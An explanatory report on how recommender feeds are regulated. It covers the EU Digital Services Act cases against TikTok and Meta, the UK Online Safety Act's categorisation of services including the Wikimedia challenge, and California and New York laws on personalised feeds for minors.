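A new ranking might reduce sharing much more across a whole platform than in a small trial. Suppose each share of a hostile post leads, on average, to 0.9 further shares. One initial share then leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or ten shares in all. Now suppose a new ranking makes people slightly less inclined to pass such posts on, and the average falls to 0.85. In a trial on a small group, members would share these posts about 6% less often. If the platform adopted the ranking for everyone, the total would fall by a third, from 10 to 6.7.

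The effects might also build up over years. Cunningham argues that the 2020 experiments would understate the overall contribution of social media because they changed one person's feed but not those of friends and family, cut exposure to political content by only about 15%, and lasted only weeks. Facebook had also already reduced partisan material by then. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, a sizeable part of the 1.1 rise since 1978.

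Cunningham nonetheless doubts that social media caused most of that rise in polarisation. It had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, much of the later growth was among people who weren't online, and other countries with social media show no consistent increase. The multiplier is a judgment about how large an effect the experiments leave possible, not an estimate of the effect ranking has had.

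Ranking can also change people's networks. In a letter to *Science*, Messing, a researcher at New York University, pointed out that suggestions of friends, pages and groups may polarise people's connections, and a trial that changes only the feed leaves those connections in place.

A trial on a few users also gives authors and publishers no reason to change what they produce. A change for everyone might give them one, as Facebook's turn to video did. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to strengthen their results, since less hostile users would share less hostile posts and creators would write more constructive ones. This is possible, but creators might learn only to sound constructive, since a post can be full of compassionate phrases and still be misleading.

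A platform could capture more of these effects by changing the ranking for whole towns or countries and comparing them with others, because friends who live near each other would then mostly have the same kind of feed. A browser extension could not reach enough users to do this. Even this trial would miss part of the effect on publishers, since a national newspaper or a creator with fans in many countries would still be making content for both groups.

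## TikTok and Meta under the EU's Digital Services Act

Regulators can require a platform to change its feed for every user at once, while researchers need the platform's help or a browser extension to change a feed. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) provides this power. It sets rules for web hosts, marketplaces, social networks and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Users and campaign groups can also go to a national court. A Dutch group used this route to change Facebook's and Instagram's feeds in the Netherlands while the Commission was still investigating.

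### A definition that covers almost any ordering

Article 3 defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to its users or to prioritise that information. The definition includes systems that do this in response to a user's search, and any system "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed".

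The Act's definition of a recommender system does not depend on prediction, engagement or profiling. A chronological feed counts because it determines the order of posts. A list of trending topics that is the same for everyone and a page of second-hand bicycles sorted by price also count. The feed that Huszár and colleagues used as their baseline for measuring amplification is itself a recommender system in EU law, which fits the argument that no way of selecting and ordering content is neutral. But the definition is so wide that it does little to identify which systems need controlling. The Act leaves that to its individual duties, most of which apply in narrower circumstances.

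The main limit is that the rules apply only to "online platforms", which the Act defines as services that store material at their users' request and make it public. Netflix's licensed films and a newspaper's own articles therefore fall outside the rules, as do private messages. The rules cover roughly what Cobbe and Singh called open systems, so Eskens's objection to officials regulating how newspapers rank their own stories mostly doesn't apply.

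The Act also classifies demotion as content moderation, rather than ordinary ranking, when a service demotes material because it is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The service must then give the author its reasons. It doesn't have to do so when a post ranks low because the model predicts few likes. This distinction is close to Lazar's test and has the same weakness, because an author who gets no notice can't tell which of the two happened.

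### The duties

| Article | Who it binds | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main ranking criteria in their terms and conditions, and make switching easy if there is more than one ranking option |
| 34 | The largest services | Assess the risks their design creates, at least once a year |
| 35 | The largest services | Reduce those risks |
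| 38 | The largest services | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system |
| 40 | The largest services | Explain their systems to regulators and give approved researchers data |

Article 27 requires a platform only to name its most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. It does not have to publish the weights. X went well beyond this requirement when it published its weights in August 2026.

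Article 38 requires TikTok and Meta to offer a recommendation option that doesn't profile the user, but that option doesn't have to be chronological. On a network of friends it may well be, but many people on a video service follow hardly anyone, and there the alternative could be a list of whatever is popular in the country. Such a list still favors the videos that get the most reactions, so engagement affects what users see even when they aren't profiled.

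Articles 34 and 35 cover what the Act calls systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. Services must consider how their recommender systems influence these risks, and the Act lists adapting those systems as a possible remedy. It sets no limits, such as a maximum number of similar videos in a row. Each company writes its own assessment and chooses its own remedies, and the Commission then has to show that they are inadequate.

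Article 40 could help outside researchers measure amplification. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and whether their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. An approved team could ask for the results of a company's own comparison group, like the 1% of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed. The article does not let researchers make a company run a new experiment.

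### TikTok's design

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the technology news site IT-Online. It closed the part of the case on advertising transparency in December 2025, after TikTok made binding commitments. On the other parts, it has issued preliminary findings, which are formal charges. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

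On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission also accused TikTok of ignoring obvious warning signs, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

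TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system, though it did not say how. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. According to the same article, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

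This charge treats ranking as one of several features that together keep people on the app. The approach is sensible because well-chosen videos hold attention longer when each one starts automatically. It also makes the effect of ranking hard to isolate. If TikTok switched off autoplay and people spent less time on the app, researchers could infer little about the recommender system.

The charge of 24 July 2026 concerned TikTok's recommendation of videos by minors. Minors could make their accounts public, and the "For You" feed could then show videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. Cuomo (2026) reported the Commission's view that TikTok's settings exposed minors to unwanted contact, cyberbullying and predatory behaviour. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed that TikTok stop recommending any videos by minors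 to other users through that feed.

Of all the changes the Commission has asked for, this is the simplest to check. It removes one group of authors from the inventory without changing the scoring. No one has to judge whether a particular video is harmful, and an investigator with a few test accounts could see whether TikTok had complied. The drawback is that teenagers who want an audience have a harder time finding one, even if it wouldn't harm them.

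### Rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary charge against TikTok on 6 November 2026 concerned the ranking itself. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that narrows towards one kind of content. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can harm people when the feed keeps recommending content about them.

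Officials said the case was not about removing content. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". One such video is harmless, but hundreds in succession may be harmful, particularly for a teenager with an eating disorder. A moderator reviewing one video at a time would never find the problem. This is the kind of harm for which Cobbe and Singh wanted regulators to examine patterns.

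Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm, which supports the case for testing a feed's output as well as reading its code. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did too little, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

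TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, said a fine could follow in 2027.

#### What TikTok's own assessment measured

TikTok had already acknowledged much of the risk in its 2025 risk assessment. The company uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated material on one theme and accepts that it can affect well-being even when every video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main remedy is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos.

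The assessment doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and TikTok could truthfully describe very different limits as dispersion. If someone watches 200 videos in an evening, a rule against showing two weight-loss videos in a row would still allow 100 weight-loss videos, while a limit of one in ten would allow 20.

Isola's most damaging criticism concerns the evidence for TikTok's risk rating, which was medium-high before its remedies and medium after them. TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion works on videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also gave one rating to a group of risks, from social comparison to overuse, so readers can't tell how high it judged the risk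 of rabbit holes to be.

TikTok may have had much better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that a control group of about 10% of users did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't be attributed to the missing changes, but a control group of that size would let a company measure how much dispersion reduces repetition. Twitter's 1% control group was politically interesting and mostly harmless. When a company tests a safety measure this way, the users without it bear the risk, so the public should at least be able to see the results.

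The evidence on harm is harder to assess. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to pass, so outsiders see only its conclusions. Amnesty International has published its own tests. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes one in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. The test shows what the account was exposed to, but not how such a stream affects a child's mood. Experiments on political feeds found that exposure can change a great deal while attitudes barely move. But a small average effect could hide a large one in a vulnerable minority, such as depressed teenagers.

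The Commission may not legally need to settle this, because it charges TikTok with assessing the risk badly and failing to reduce it effectively, not with injuring any particular person through its feed.

#### Taking viewing time out of the score

The Commission wants TikTok, for example, to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length. The Commission objects that viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button.

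A simplified score with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a service scores each video as 10 times the chance that a user will watch it to the end, minus 40 times the chance that the user will tap "not interested".

| | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
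| Cooking video | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The user is five times as likely to reject the weight-loss video, but it still ranks first because the user is also twice as likely to watch it to the end. If the ranking ignored viewing time, the cooking video would come first. Doubling the penalty for "not interested" would also put the cooking video first, with a score of 2.2 against 2.0 for the weight-loss video. Removing a signal is easier to specify and check, though, because changing the penalty would require a regulator to argue about the right size of a number that TikTok can quickly change.

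Dropping viewing time from the ranking also applies to every video alike, and nobody has to judge what a video is about. It therefore avoids the hardest part of Keller's objection to laws about amplification. Dispersion requires someone to decide which videos are about sadness, and a classifier that gets this wrong might show users fewer videos by people describing their recovery.

It is less clear whether this would work. Viewing time lets TikTok learn a newcomer's tastes within minutes, and most people rarely tap buttons. Without viewing time, the feed might fall back on whatever is popular. The Commission also says that the system treats repeated likes as a sign of interest, so a user who likes weight-loss videos would keep receiving them. A person with an eating disorder may also ask for dieting videos explicitly. Giving more weight to stated wishes would help people who watch things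 they'd rather not, but it would do little for people who ask for videos that harm them.

Officials described the case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. Martin reports that the act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Its effect will depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted, since a feed that used viewing time and one question about favourite hobbies could arguably comply.

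### Meta, and doubts about the legal basis

The Commission brought a similar charge against Meta on 10 July 2026. It asked the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook continues.

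*Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of that decision contestable and reads the decision mainly as strategy and symbolism. This criticism has some merit, since the Act doesn't forbid infinite scroll or engagement-based ranking, and it leaves companies a choice of remedies. It is also very hard to tell what would satisfy "less engagement-oriented", because a company that cut the weight on likes from 1.0 to 0.9 would in some sense have complied.

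On the other hand, a duty to reduce risks effectively would mean little if the Commission could never call a design too risky. Still, it is unsatisfactory that companies learn the standard only when they are charged with missing it. Dittmer also criticizes the Act's approach, but for slowing enforcement, because it starts from the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove that they fall short. Dittmer wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies prove they meet them. The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act might supply some of these standards. Isola expects that it may require accessible controls for switching off autoplay and infinite scroll.

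### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Courts do not need to estimate harm to enforce the right to a feed without profiling, and one enforced it within weeks. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group in the Netherlands, sued Meta in September 2025, using a fast procedure for urgent cases because a Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour on 2 October.

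Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta hid them behind a logo, and people who chose one lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section and back.

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Article 38 guarantees a ranking option without profiling, and Article 27 requires platforms with several options to let users select the one they prefer in the section where the ranking happens. Users who deliberately choose the option without profiling do not reverse that choice just by tapping from the home page to Reels, the section for short videos. An option that resets itself is therefore not meaningfully the user's preferred option. The judges added that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice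 fatigue", so the design conflicted with Article 25, the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces. They also linked the right to choose to elections, because voters need freedom in how they gather information.

The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they changed sections or closed the app, and to put the option in plain sight on the pages where it was hard to find, including Reels on both services. It cited the comments section in Meta's own products as a model, where a user can simply tap "For you" or "Latest". CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives the penalty as €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

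Meta argued that any order should end with the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta could carry it out. An appeal court gave the company until 31 December, so the election the case was meant to protect took place under the old design. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% of users didn't get them until at least mid-March, a delay the company blamed on bugs.

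Meta also appealed. One day before the hearing it dropped every objection except procedural ones, chiefly that the matter was not urgent, so the appeal court did not hear its argument that its old controls were good enough. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the ruling and, as Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reported, raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

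Meta also complained that the Commission and the European regulators should decide such questions, not courts in individual countries. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, since the Act allows private lawsuits. Leaving the questions to national courts does have a real drawback, because a Dutch user now has a different version of Instagram from a Belgian one. But the Commission had given no official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of a switch, so it's hard to blame a national court for interpreting the article on its own.

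The ruling is also narrower than some descriptions of it, because the Act guarantees only a feed without profiling. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, describes the protected choice as a chronological, non-algorithmic feed. Meta has to make the feed without profiling easy to find and keep, but it still decides much of what appears there.

### How many people use the switch

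Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use these controls. The Commission was still looking for an answer in August 2025, when it advertised a contract for research into how often users change their recommendation settings, including how many switch to a feed without profiling. The largest services had by then been required to offer such a feed for about two years.

The best figure among the studies of X comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that about a quarter of their participants were using the chronological feed before the experiment began. That is probably a high estimate for other services, because X puts the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen and the participants were regular users who had agreed to join a study. Far fewer people will find the option on a service that hides it.

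Even people who find the alternative to the ranked feed may not keep using it. The Facebook and Instagram users whom Guess and colleagues moved to chronological feeds in 2020 spent much less time on the platforms, and the X users surveyed by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the ranked selection overall. Low use could therefore mean that people like ranked feeds, that they have never seen the alternative, or that the alternative is poor. The Amsterdam ruling should help to separate these explanations, because Dutch users now have a visible option that stays on and other Europeans don't. Any difference between Meta's usage figures for the Netherlands and, say, Belgium would be a fair estimate of how much hiding and resetting the option had affected its use. Researchers could ask for those figures under Article 40.

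An option that few people use can't do much for the public. If 5% of users switch, and switching halves what they see of some harmful theme, total exposure falls by 2.5%. The people who switch are also likely to be those who already worry about their feeds. Isola notes that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by what they achieve, and a regulator could make the same mistake.

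Australia also proposed an off switch for ranked feeds in September 2026, called "My feed, my way". Experts have doubted whether it would achieve much. One reason for doubt is that Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's ranking off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. For a service like TikTok, such a proposal also has to specify what replaces the ranked feed, since there may be no list of friends to fall back on.

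In October 2026 Meta introduced controls that accept instructions in users' own words. These suit people who want less of one subject but don't want to turn off the ranked feed entirely, though users have to know what to ask for. Written instructions could also fail in the same way the Commission says TikTok's "not interested" button does. If they only slightly adjust scores that still depend mostly on predicted engagement, a user who asks for fewer weight-loss videos but lingers on each one may keep getting them. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving identical instructions to pairs of accounts, having one account in each pair linger on the unwanted videos while the other scrolls past, and comparing the two feeds a week later.

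### X

The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023, longer than it has investigated TikTok, but has made less progress on ranking. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and the obstacles it created for researchers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and widened the older case to cover the risks of X's recommender system, including the switch to Grok-based ranking.

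Officials described the November charge against TikTok as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social network's engagement-based recommendations, so X had presumably received no such charge by then. X's publication of its code and weights doesn't settle whether it complies with the Act, because Article 34 requires a company to assess how its ranking affects people, and the weights show only what goes into the ranking score.

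## Wikipedia and the UK's definition of a content recommender system

The EU's strictest rules apply to any online platform with enough users, but the top tier of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers only large services that also use a "content recommender system". The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, went to court in 2025 because it feared that the definition of this term covered Wikipedia.

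The Act requires all services that carry users' content to tackle illegal material, and to protect children who are likely to use them. Services in the top tier, Category 1, have extra duties, few of which concern ranking. For example, they must offer adults identity checks and a way to filter out unverified users, and must act against scam advertising. The filter conflicts with how Wikipedia works, because its volunteers, many of them anonymous, edit one another's sentences. Eleven people wrote the first sentence of an article on Queen Elizabeth II, and removing the unverified contributors' words could leave it meaningless.

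### The wording and the thresholds

The *Threshold Conditions Regulations* (2025), which the technology secretary made under the Act, set the conditions for Category 1. User numbers are monthly averages, normally over six months, and include people without accounts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, keeps a list of "emerging" services that come close to meeting the Category 1 conditions.

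| Status | Monthly UK users | Features required |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Over 34 million | Content recommender system |
| Category 1 | Over 7 million | Content recommender system, and a way for users to share each other's posts within the service |
| Emerging list, with no extra duties | At least 25.5 million | None |
| Emerging list, with no extra duties | At least 5.25 million | Both of the above |

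The regulations define a content recommender system as one whose algorithm, using "machine learning or other techniques", determines or "otherwise affects" how one user's content "may be encountered by other users of the service". The definition is very wide, since even sorting posts by date is a technique that affects how people come across them. The EU's definition is about as wide, but it doesn't determine which companies enter the top tier.

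Ofcom had proposed similar wording with an extra sentence saying that services typically rely on these systems to encourage engagement with content. The government left that sentence out. Because of the word "typically", the sentence would not have excluded anything from the definition, but it would have given a court some idea of the definition's purpose.

### Why recommenders became the test

The Act required ministers to consider the effect of a service's size and features on how "easily, quickly and widely" its users' content spreads. In the High Court judgment *Wikimedia v Secretary of State*, Johnson (2025) calls this "viral dissemination".

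Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024), the regulator's advice to ministers, reported little research on the question and no consensus. Ofcom therefore recorded the features of 101 services that each reached at least 5% of British internet users aged 15 or over. Forty-four had a content recommender system, and 31 let users forward posts to others on the same service.

Ofcom reasoned that a recommender shows posts to new audiences, and that forwarding lets users do the same. It judged that a recommender was enough for posts to spread easily, quickly and widely on a service used by about 34 million people, half the population. It judged that forwarding was also needed on a service used by about 7 million, a tenth of the population. It rejected a test based only on user numbers because some very popular services exist mainly for private conversation.

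The reasoning is plausible, but the survey of features could not show how much further posts travelled because of a recommender. The staff also seem to have used a narrower definition than the legal one. Their examples were feeds that suggest text, images or videos, whereas a literal reading would have produced a number much higher than 44, because almost any large service uses software to arrange its users' content.

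### Amazon, eBay and Google Maps

In March 2024 officials asked the technology secretary to accept the advice, but she was unhappy with it. She worried that the rules would cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and would miss small, risky services. Officials explained that Category 1 was aimed at services with a strong influence on public debate, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and children.

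In April the Mid Size Platform Group, made up of seven companies and charities including Wikimedia, objected to the definition. The group wrote that it would cover "essentially any platform in the sector which organises content in any way". It pointed out that some recommenders exist to make material from users with good safety records more visible. It wanted exemptions for safety systems, suggestions based only on past purchases, and systems that play a minor part in a service.

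Officials looked for a way to leave Wikipedia out. They considered excluding charities, excluding services without paid advertising, limiting the definition to recommenders "integral" to a service, and counting only the users who interact with the recommender. They advised against all of these for lack of evidence. Companies reveal little about their recommenders and change them often, so a narrower definition might have excluded a service that should be covered.

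Ofcom had told officials that it lacked the legal power to research the matter further until the first regulations were in force. The government therefore had to define "content recommender system" before Ofcom could gather the evidence needed for a good definition.

A new government took office in July 2024, and one of its ministers, Baroness Jones, raised the same worry about Amazon, eBay, Google Maps and Google Photos, though she was apparently less concerned about Wikipedia. Officials again advised against changing the definition, and Jones agreed "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act". The regulations took effect in February 2025.

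Counting only the people who use the recommender looks like the most promising of the rejected ideas. It would have covered TikTok, where nearly everybody uses the ranked feed, and excluded tools that serve a handful of volunteers. Officials thought a related test would be very difficult to apply because it required measuring the time people spent viewing recommended content. Recording whether someone has opened a feed is easier, although companies would still have to agree on what counts as using it.

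### The New Pages Feed

Wikipedia contains many small pieces of software that arrange its pages, although most readers come for a particular article and never see anything like a social media feed. The main example in the court case was the New Pages Feed.

This tool lists recently created articles so that experienced volunteers can check them. It can filter and sort the list, predict an article's quality, and label articles that are very short, cite no sources or have no links from other articles. These algorithms affect how one user's writing reaches another, but the tool's purpose is to limit the spread of bad articles, so it is closer to content moderation than to a feed that promotes posts.

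Whether a tool for checking new Wikipedia pages counts as a content recommender system depends partly on whether the volunteers who use it count as users of the service. The Online Safety Act doesn't treat people working for a service, even unpaid, as its users while they are doing that work. If the volunteers who check new pages fall into this group, a tool that only they can see may be excluded from the assessment. This was awkward for Wikimedia, which prides itself on its editors' independence from the foundation.

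Wikipedia's search function is harder to exclude from the definition because it is open to everybody and ranks articles by relevance. Treating checkers as staff would not exclude it. Wikimedia had told Ofcom that any recommending or sharing features on the site were mostly secondary and rarely brought content to large numbers of people.

Wikipedia had about 26 million monthly users in the UK, far above the 7 million threshold. Wikimedia said that if Ofcom found that the site had both a recommender and a sharing function, it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers or remove useful features.

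### The ruling of 11 August 2025

Wikimedia sued with one of Wikipedia's volunteer administrators, who remained anonymous because of threats against administrators. They made four arguments:

- Ministers had not properly considered how the features affect the spread of content, as the Act required.
- The regulations were irrational because they covered features that don't make anything go viral.
- They breached the rights to privacy, free expression and free association.
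- They treated a charity in the same way as large commercial social networks, which was discriminatory or irrational.

Johnson dismissed the claim. On the first argument, he held that the Act required only a general assessment, and that ministers had knowingly accepted a rule that would produce some odd results. On the second, he accepted that the test might cover services with no real risk of viral spread. But a broad rule can be rational even if it covers too much and too little, and he noted that nobody had worked out a better one.

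Wikimedia had suggested taking account of the time people spend on a service. People spent about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours on the services owned by Meta and by Google's parent company. Johnson thought this proposal was based more on Wikipedia's characteristics than on any evidence linking time spent to the spread of content.

Johnson agreed that governments usually need fixed thresholds when they have thousands of decisions to make, as with welfare benefits. Category 1 was likely to contain fewer than 20 services, so a regulator could have assessed each individually. But Parliament had decided that the category should depend on user numbers and features, and the court could not change that.

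The human rights arguments failed because the claimants could not show that the regulations affected them. Wikimedia argued in court that Wikipedia was "likely" to be in Category 1, but it had told Ofcom that it wasn't. Neither Wikimedia nor the government asked the judge to rule on the question.

Johnson therefore left it to Ofcom to decide whether Wikipedia uses a content recommender system. He warned that the ruling did not give a "green light" to a regime that seriously impeded the site, and that ministers might have to amend the regulations or create an exemption if Wikipedia could not continue under the existing ones. He also thought the identity filter might be workable if readers who chose it saw only pages written entirely by verified editors. Those readers would have chosen to see very little of Wikipedia.

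The case delayed obligations for the whole tier. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan* that Ofcom had rethought its approach to proportionality as a result. The consumer group Which? complained that large companies would not have to answer for scam advertisements on their sites until 2027.

### The register

Ofcom published its register on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, 2026). Some accounts also mention 30 June, the date of Ofcom's *Categorisation Impact Assessment Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which Ofcom described the register as still to come.

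Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 11 services in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. In 2024, the regulator had expected 12 to 16.

Amazon and Google Maps are not on the register. eBay is in Category 2B, a lower tier for services with private messaging and more than 3 million UK users. Ofcom refused, on grounds of cost, a request for correspondence explaining why Amazon and Google Maps are absent (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It had noted in 2024 that some retail services might be exempt from the Act, which could explain Amazon's absence.

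Wikipedia is on the emerging list, along with iMessage, Messenger and Threads. Its entry lists only the 34 million threshold, which means it has at least 25.5 million users, three-quarters of that figure. A service with more than 7 million users is in Category 1 if it has both a recommender and a sharing function, so Ofcom must have decided that Wikipedia lacks at least one of them.

The entry doesn't show whether Wikipedia lacks a recommender or a sharing function. If it has no recommender, it can grow without entering Category 1. If it has a recommender but no sharing function, it would enter Category 1 on passing 34 million users. In its *FAQs* (2026), Ofcom promises to publish the decisions on services in the three categories, but that doesn't clearly include Wikipedia.

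In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for Wikimedia, attributes the outcome to "a novel reading of the law" and wants a formal exemption because Ofcom could change its mind. This is reasonable, since the government can exempt low-risk types of service, and an exemption would not depend on how a regulator interprets "recommender".

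Threads, Meta's rival to X, is on the list for the opposite reason. According to its entry, it has both a recommender and a sharing function but no more than 7 million UK users. By Ofcom's reasoning, these are the features that make posts go viral. Threads would enter Category 1, and take on the extra duties, if its average number of UK users rose above 7 million.

The definition does seem to distinguish between messaging services. iMessage and Messenger both have well over 7 million users and let people forward messages, but neither is in Category 1, so Ofcom presumably found no recommender in either. WhatsApp is in Category 1, perhaps because of Channels, its public broadcast feature. Ofcom therefore applies the test more selectively than its wording suggests, but outsiders will not know how until they can read its decisions.

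### Children's recommendations

Ofcom's rules on children's feeds don't depend on the register. Its Protection of Children code, in force since July 2025, applies to services that children are likely to use. Services whose feeds risk showing children harmful content should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. They should also make other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominent. A company can use different measures if they protect children equally well.

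This avoids the problem Wikipedia had. A recommender that shows children nothing harmful needs no change, however many people use it, and risky services aren't exempt because they are small. The weakness is that software has to recognise the harmful material and work out which users are children.

Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's log of developments, records that on 22 October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory report on content harmful to children. Most children said they had seen harmful content in a four-week period, and exposure had not changed significantly in the nine months after the duties began, which Ofcom called "concerning". The finding does not prove that companies ignored the code, because children also see such material in messages and searches, and these routes are hard to separate in a survey.

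Ofcom is now testing recommender systems more directly. In June it announced that it would set up accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and record what social media and video services recommended to them. In May it had said it would consider using new inspection powers to examine recommender feeds. The enforcement cases in Reed Smith's log are mostly about pornography sites, chat services and illegal images.

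The October report recommended adding content about depression and body stigma to the Act's list of priority harms. The European Commission is concerned about similar subjects on TikTok, but it wants the company to change which signals its feed uses. The British approach, like TikTok's dispersion software, depends on sorting videos by subject.

The government has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and the first regulations could come in spring 2027. According to Reed Smith, the ban would cover services that use algorithms, let users post and have social interaction as their purpose. This test of purpose would probably exclude an encyclopaedia, and the Category 1 regulations have no equivalent. The rules on recommendations would remain important for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could still use these services.

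## American laws on personalised feeds for minors

California and New York regulate children's feeds based on the data used to build them. A service needs a parent's consent to use what it knows about a child to choose or order posts, but not to show the latest posts from accounts the child follows. Officials don't have to judge any post or estimate how far it spread. Companies have sued over both laws, arguing that a personalised feed is a form of speech.

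### What counts as an addictive feed

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) and New York's SAFE for Kids Act both date from 2024 and protect people under 18. The table's California entries come from Judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and its New York entries come from a news report, *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

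| | California, SB 976 | New York, SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted feed | Users' posts that a service selects or orders, "in whole or in part", using information from or about the user or the user's device | A feed that a service personalises using information about the user or device |
| Search | Exempt if the search terms aren't tied to the user or device | Can fall outside the definition |
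| Followed accounts | Exempt if the user "expressly and unambiguously" asked for that creator's posts | Can fall outside the definition |
| Way round the restriction | Verifiable parental consent | Verifiable parental consent |
| Age checks | From 1 January 2027 | From 25 January 2027 |
| Night-time notifications | A court has blocked this part | Need separate parental permission between midnight and 6 a.m. |

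California's law has no specific exception for chronological feeds. Read alone, its main clause would cover a chronological feed for the same reason the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would, because the feed relies on the list of accounts a user follows. The feed is still exempt because following an account presumably counts as asking for that creator's posts.

Suppose a 14-year-old follows 40 accounts. Under SB 976, a service can show those accounts' posts newest first. It can also show the country's most-watched videos, since everyone gets the same list. But it apparently can't rank even the 40 accounts' posts by how likely this teenager is to tap on each one. The law therefore restricts profiling but not other kinds of engagement-based ranking.

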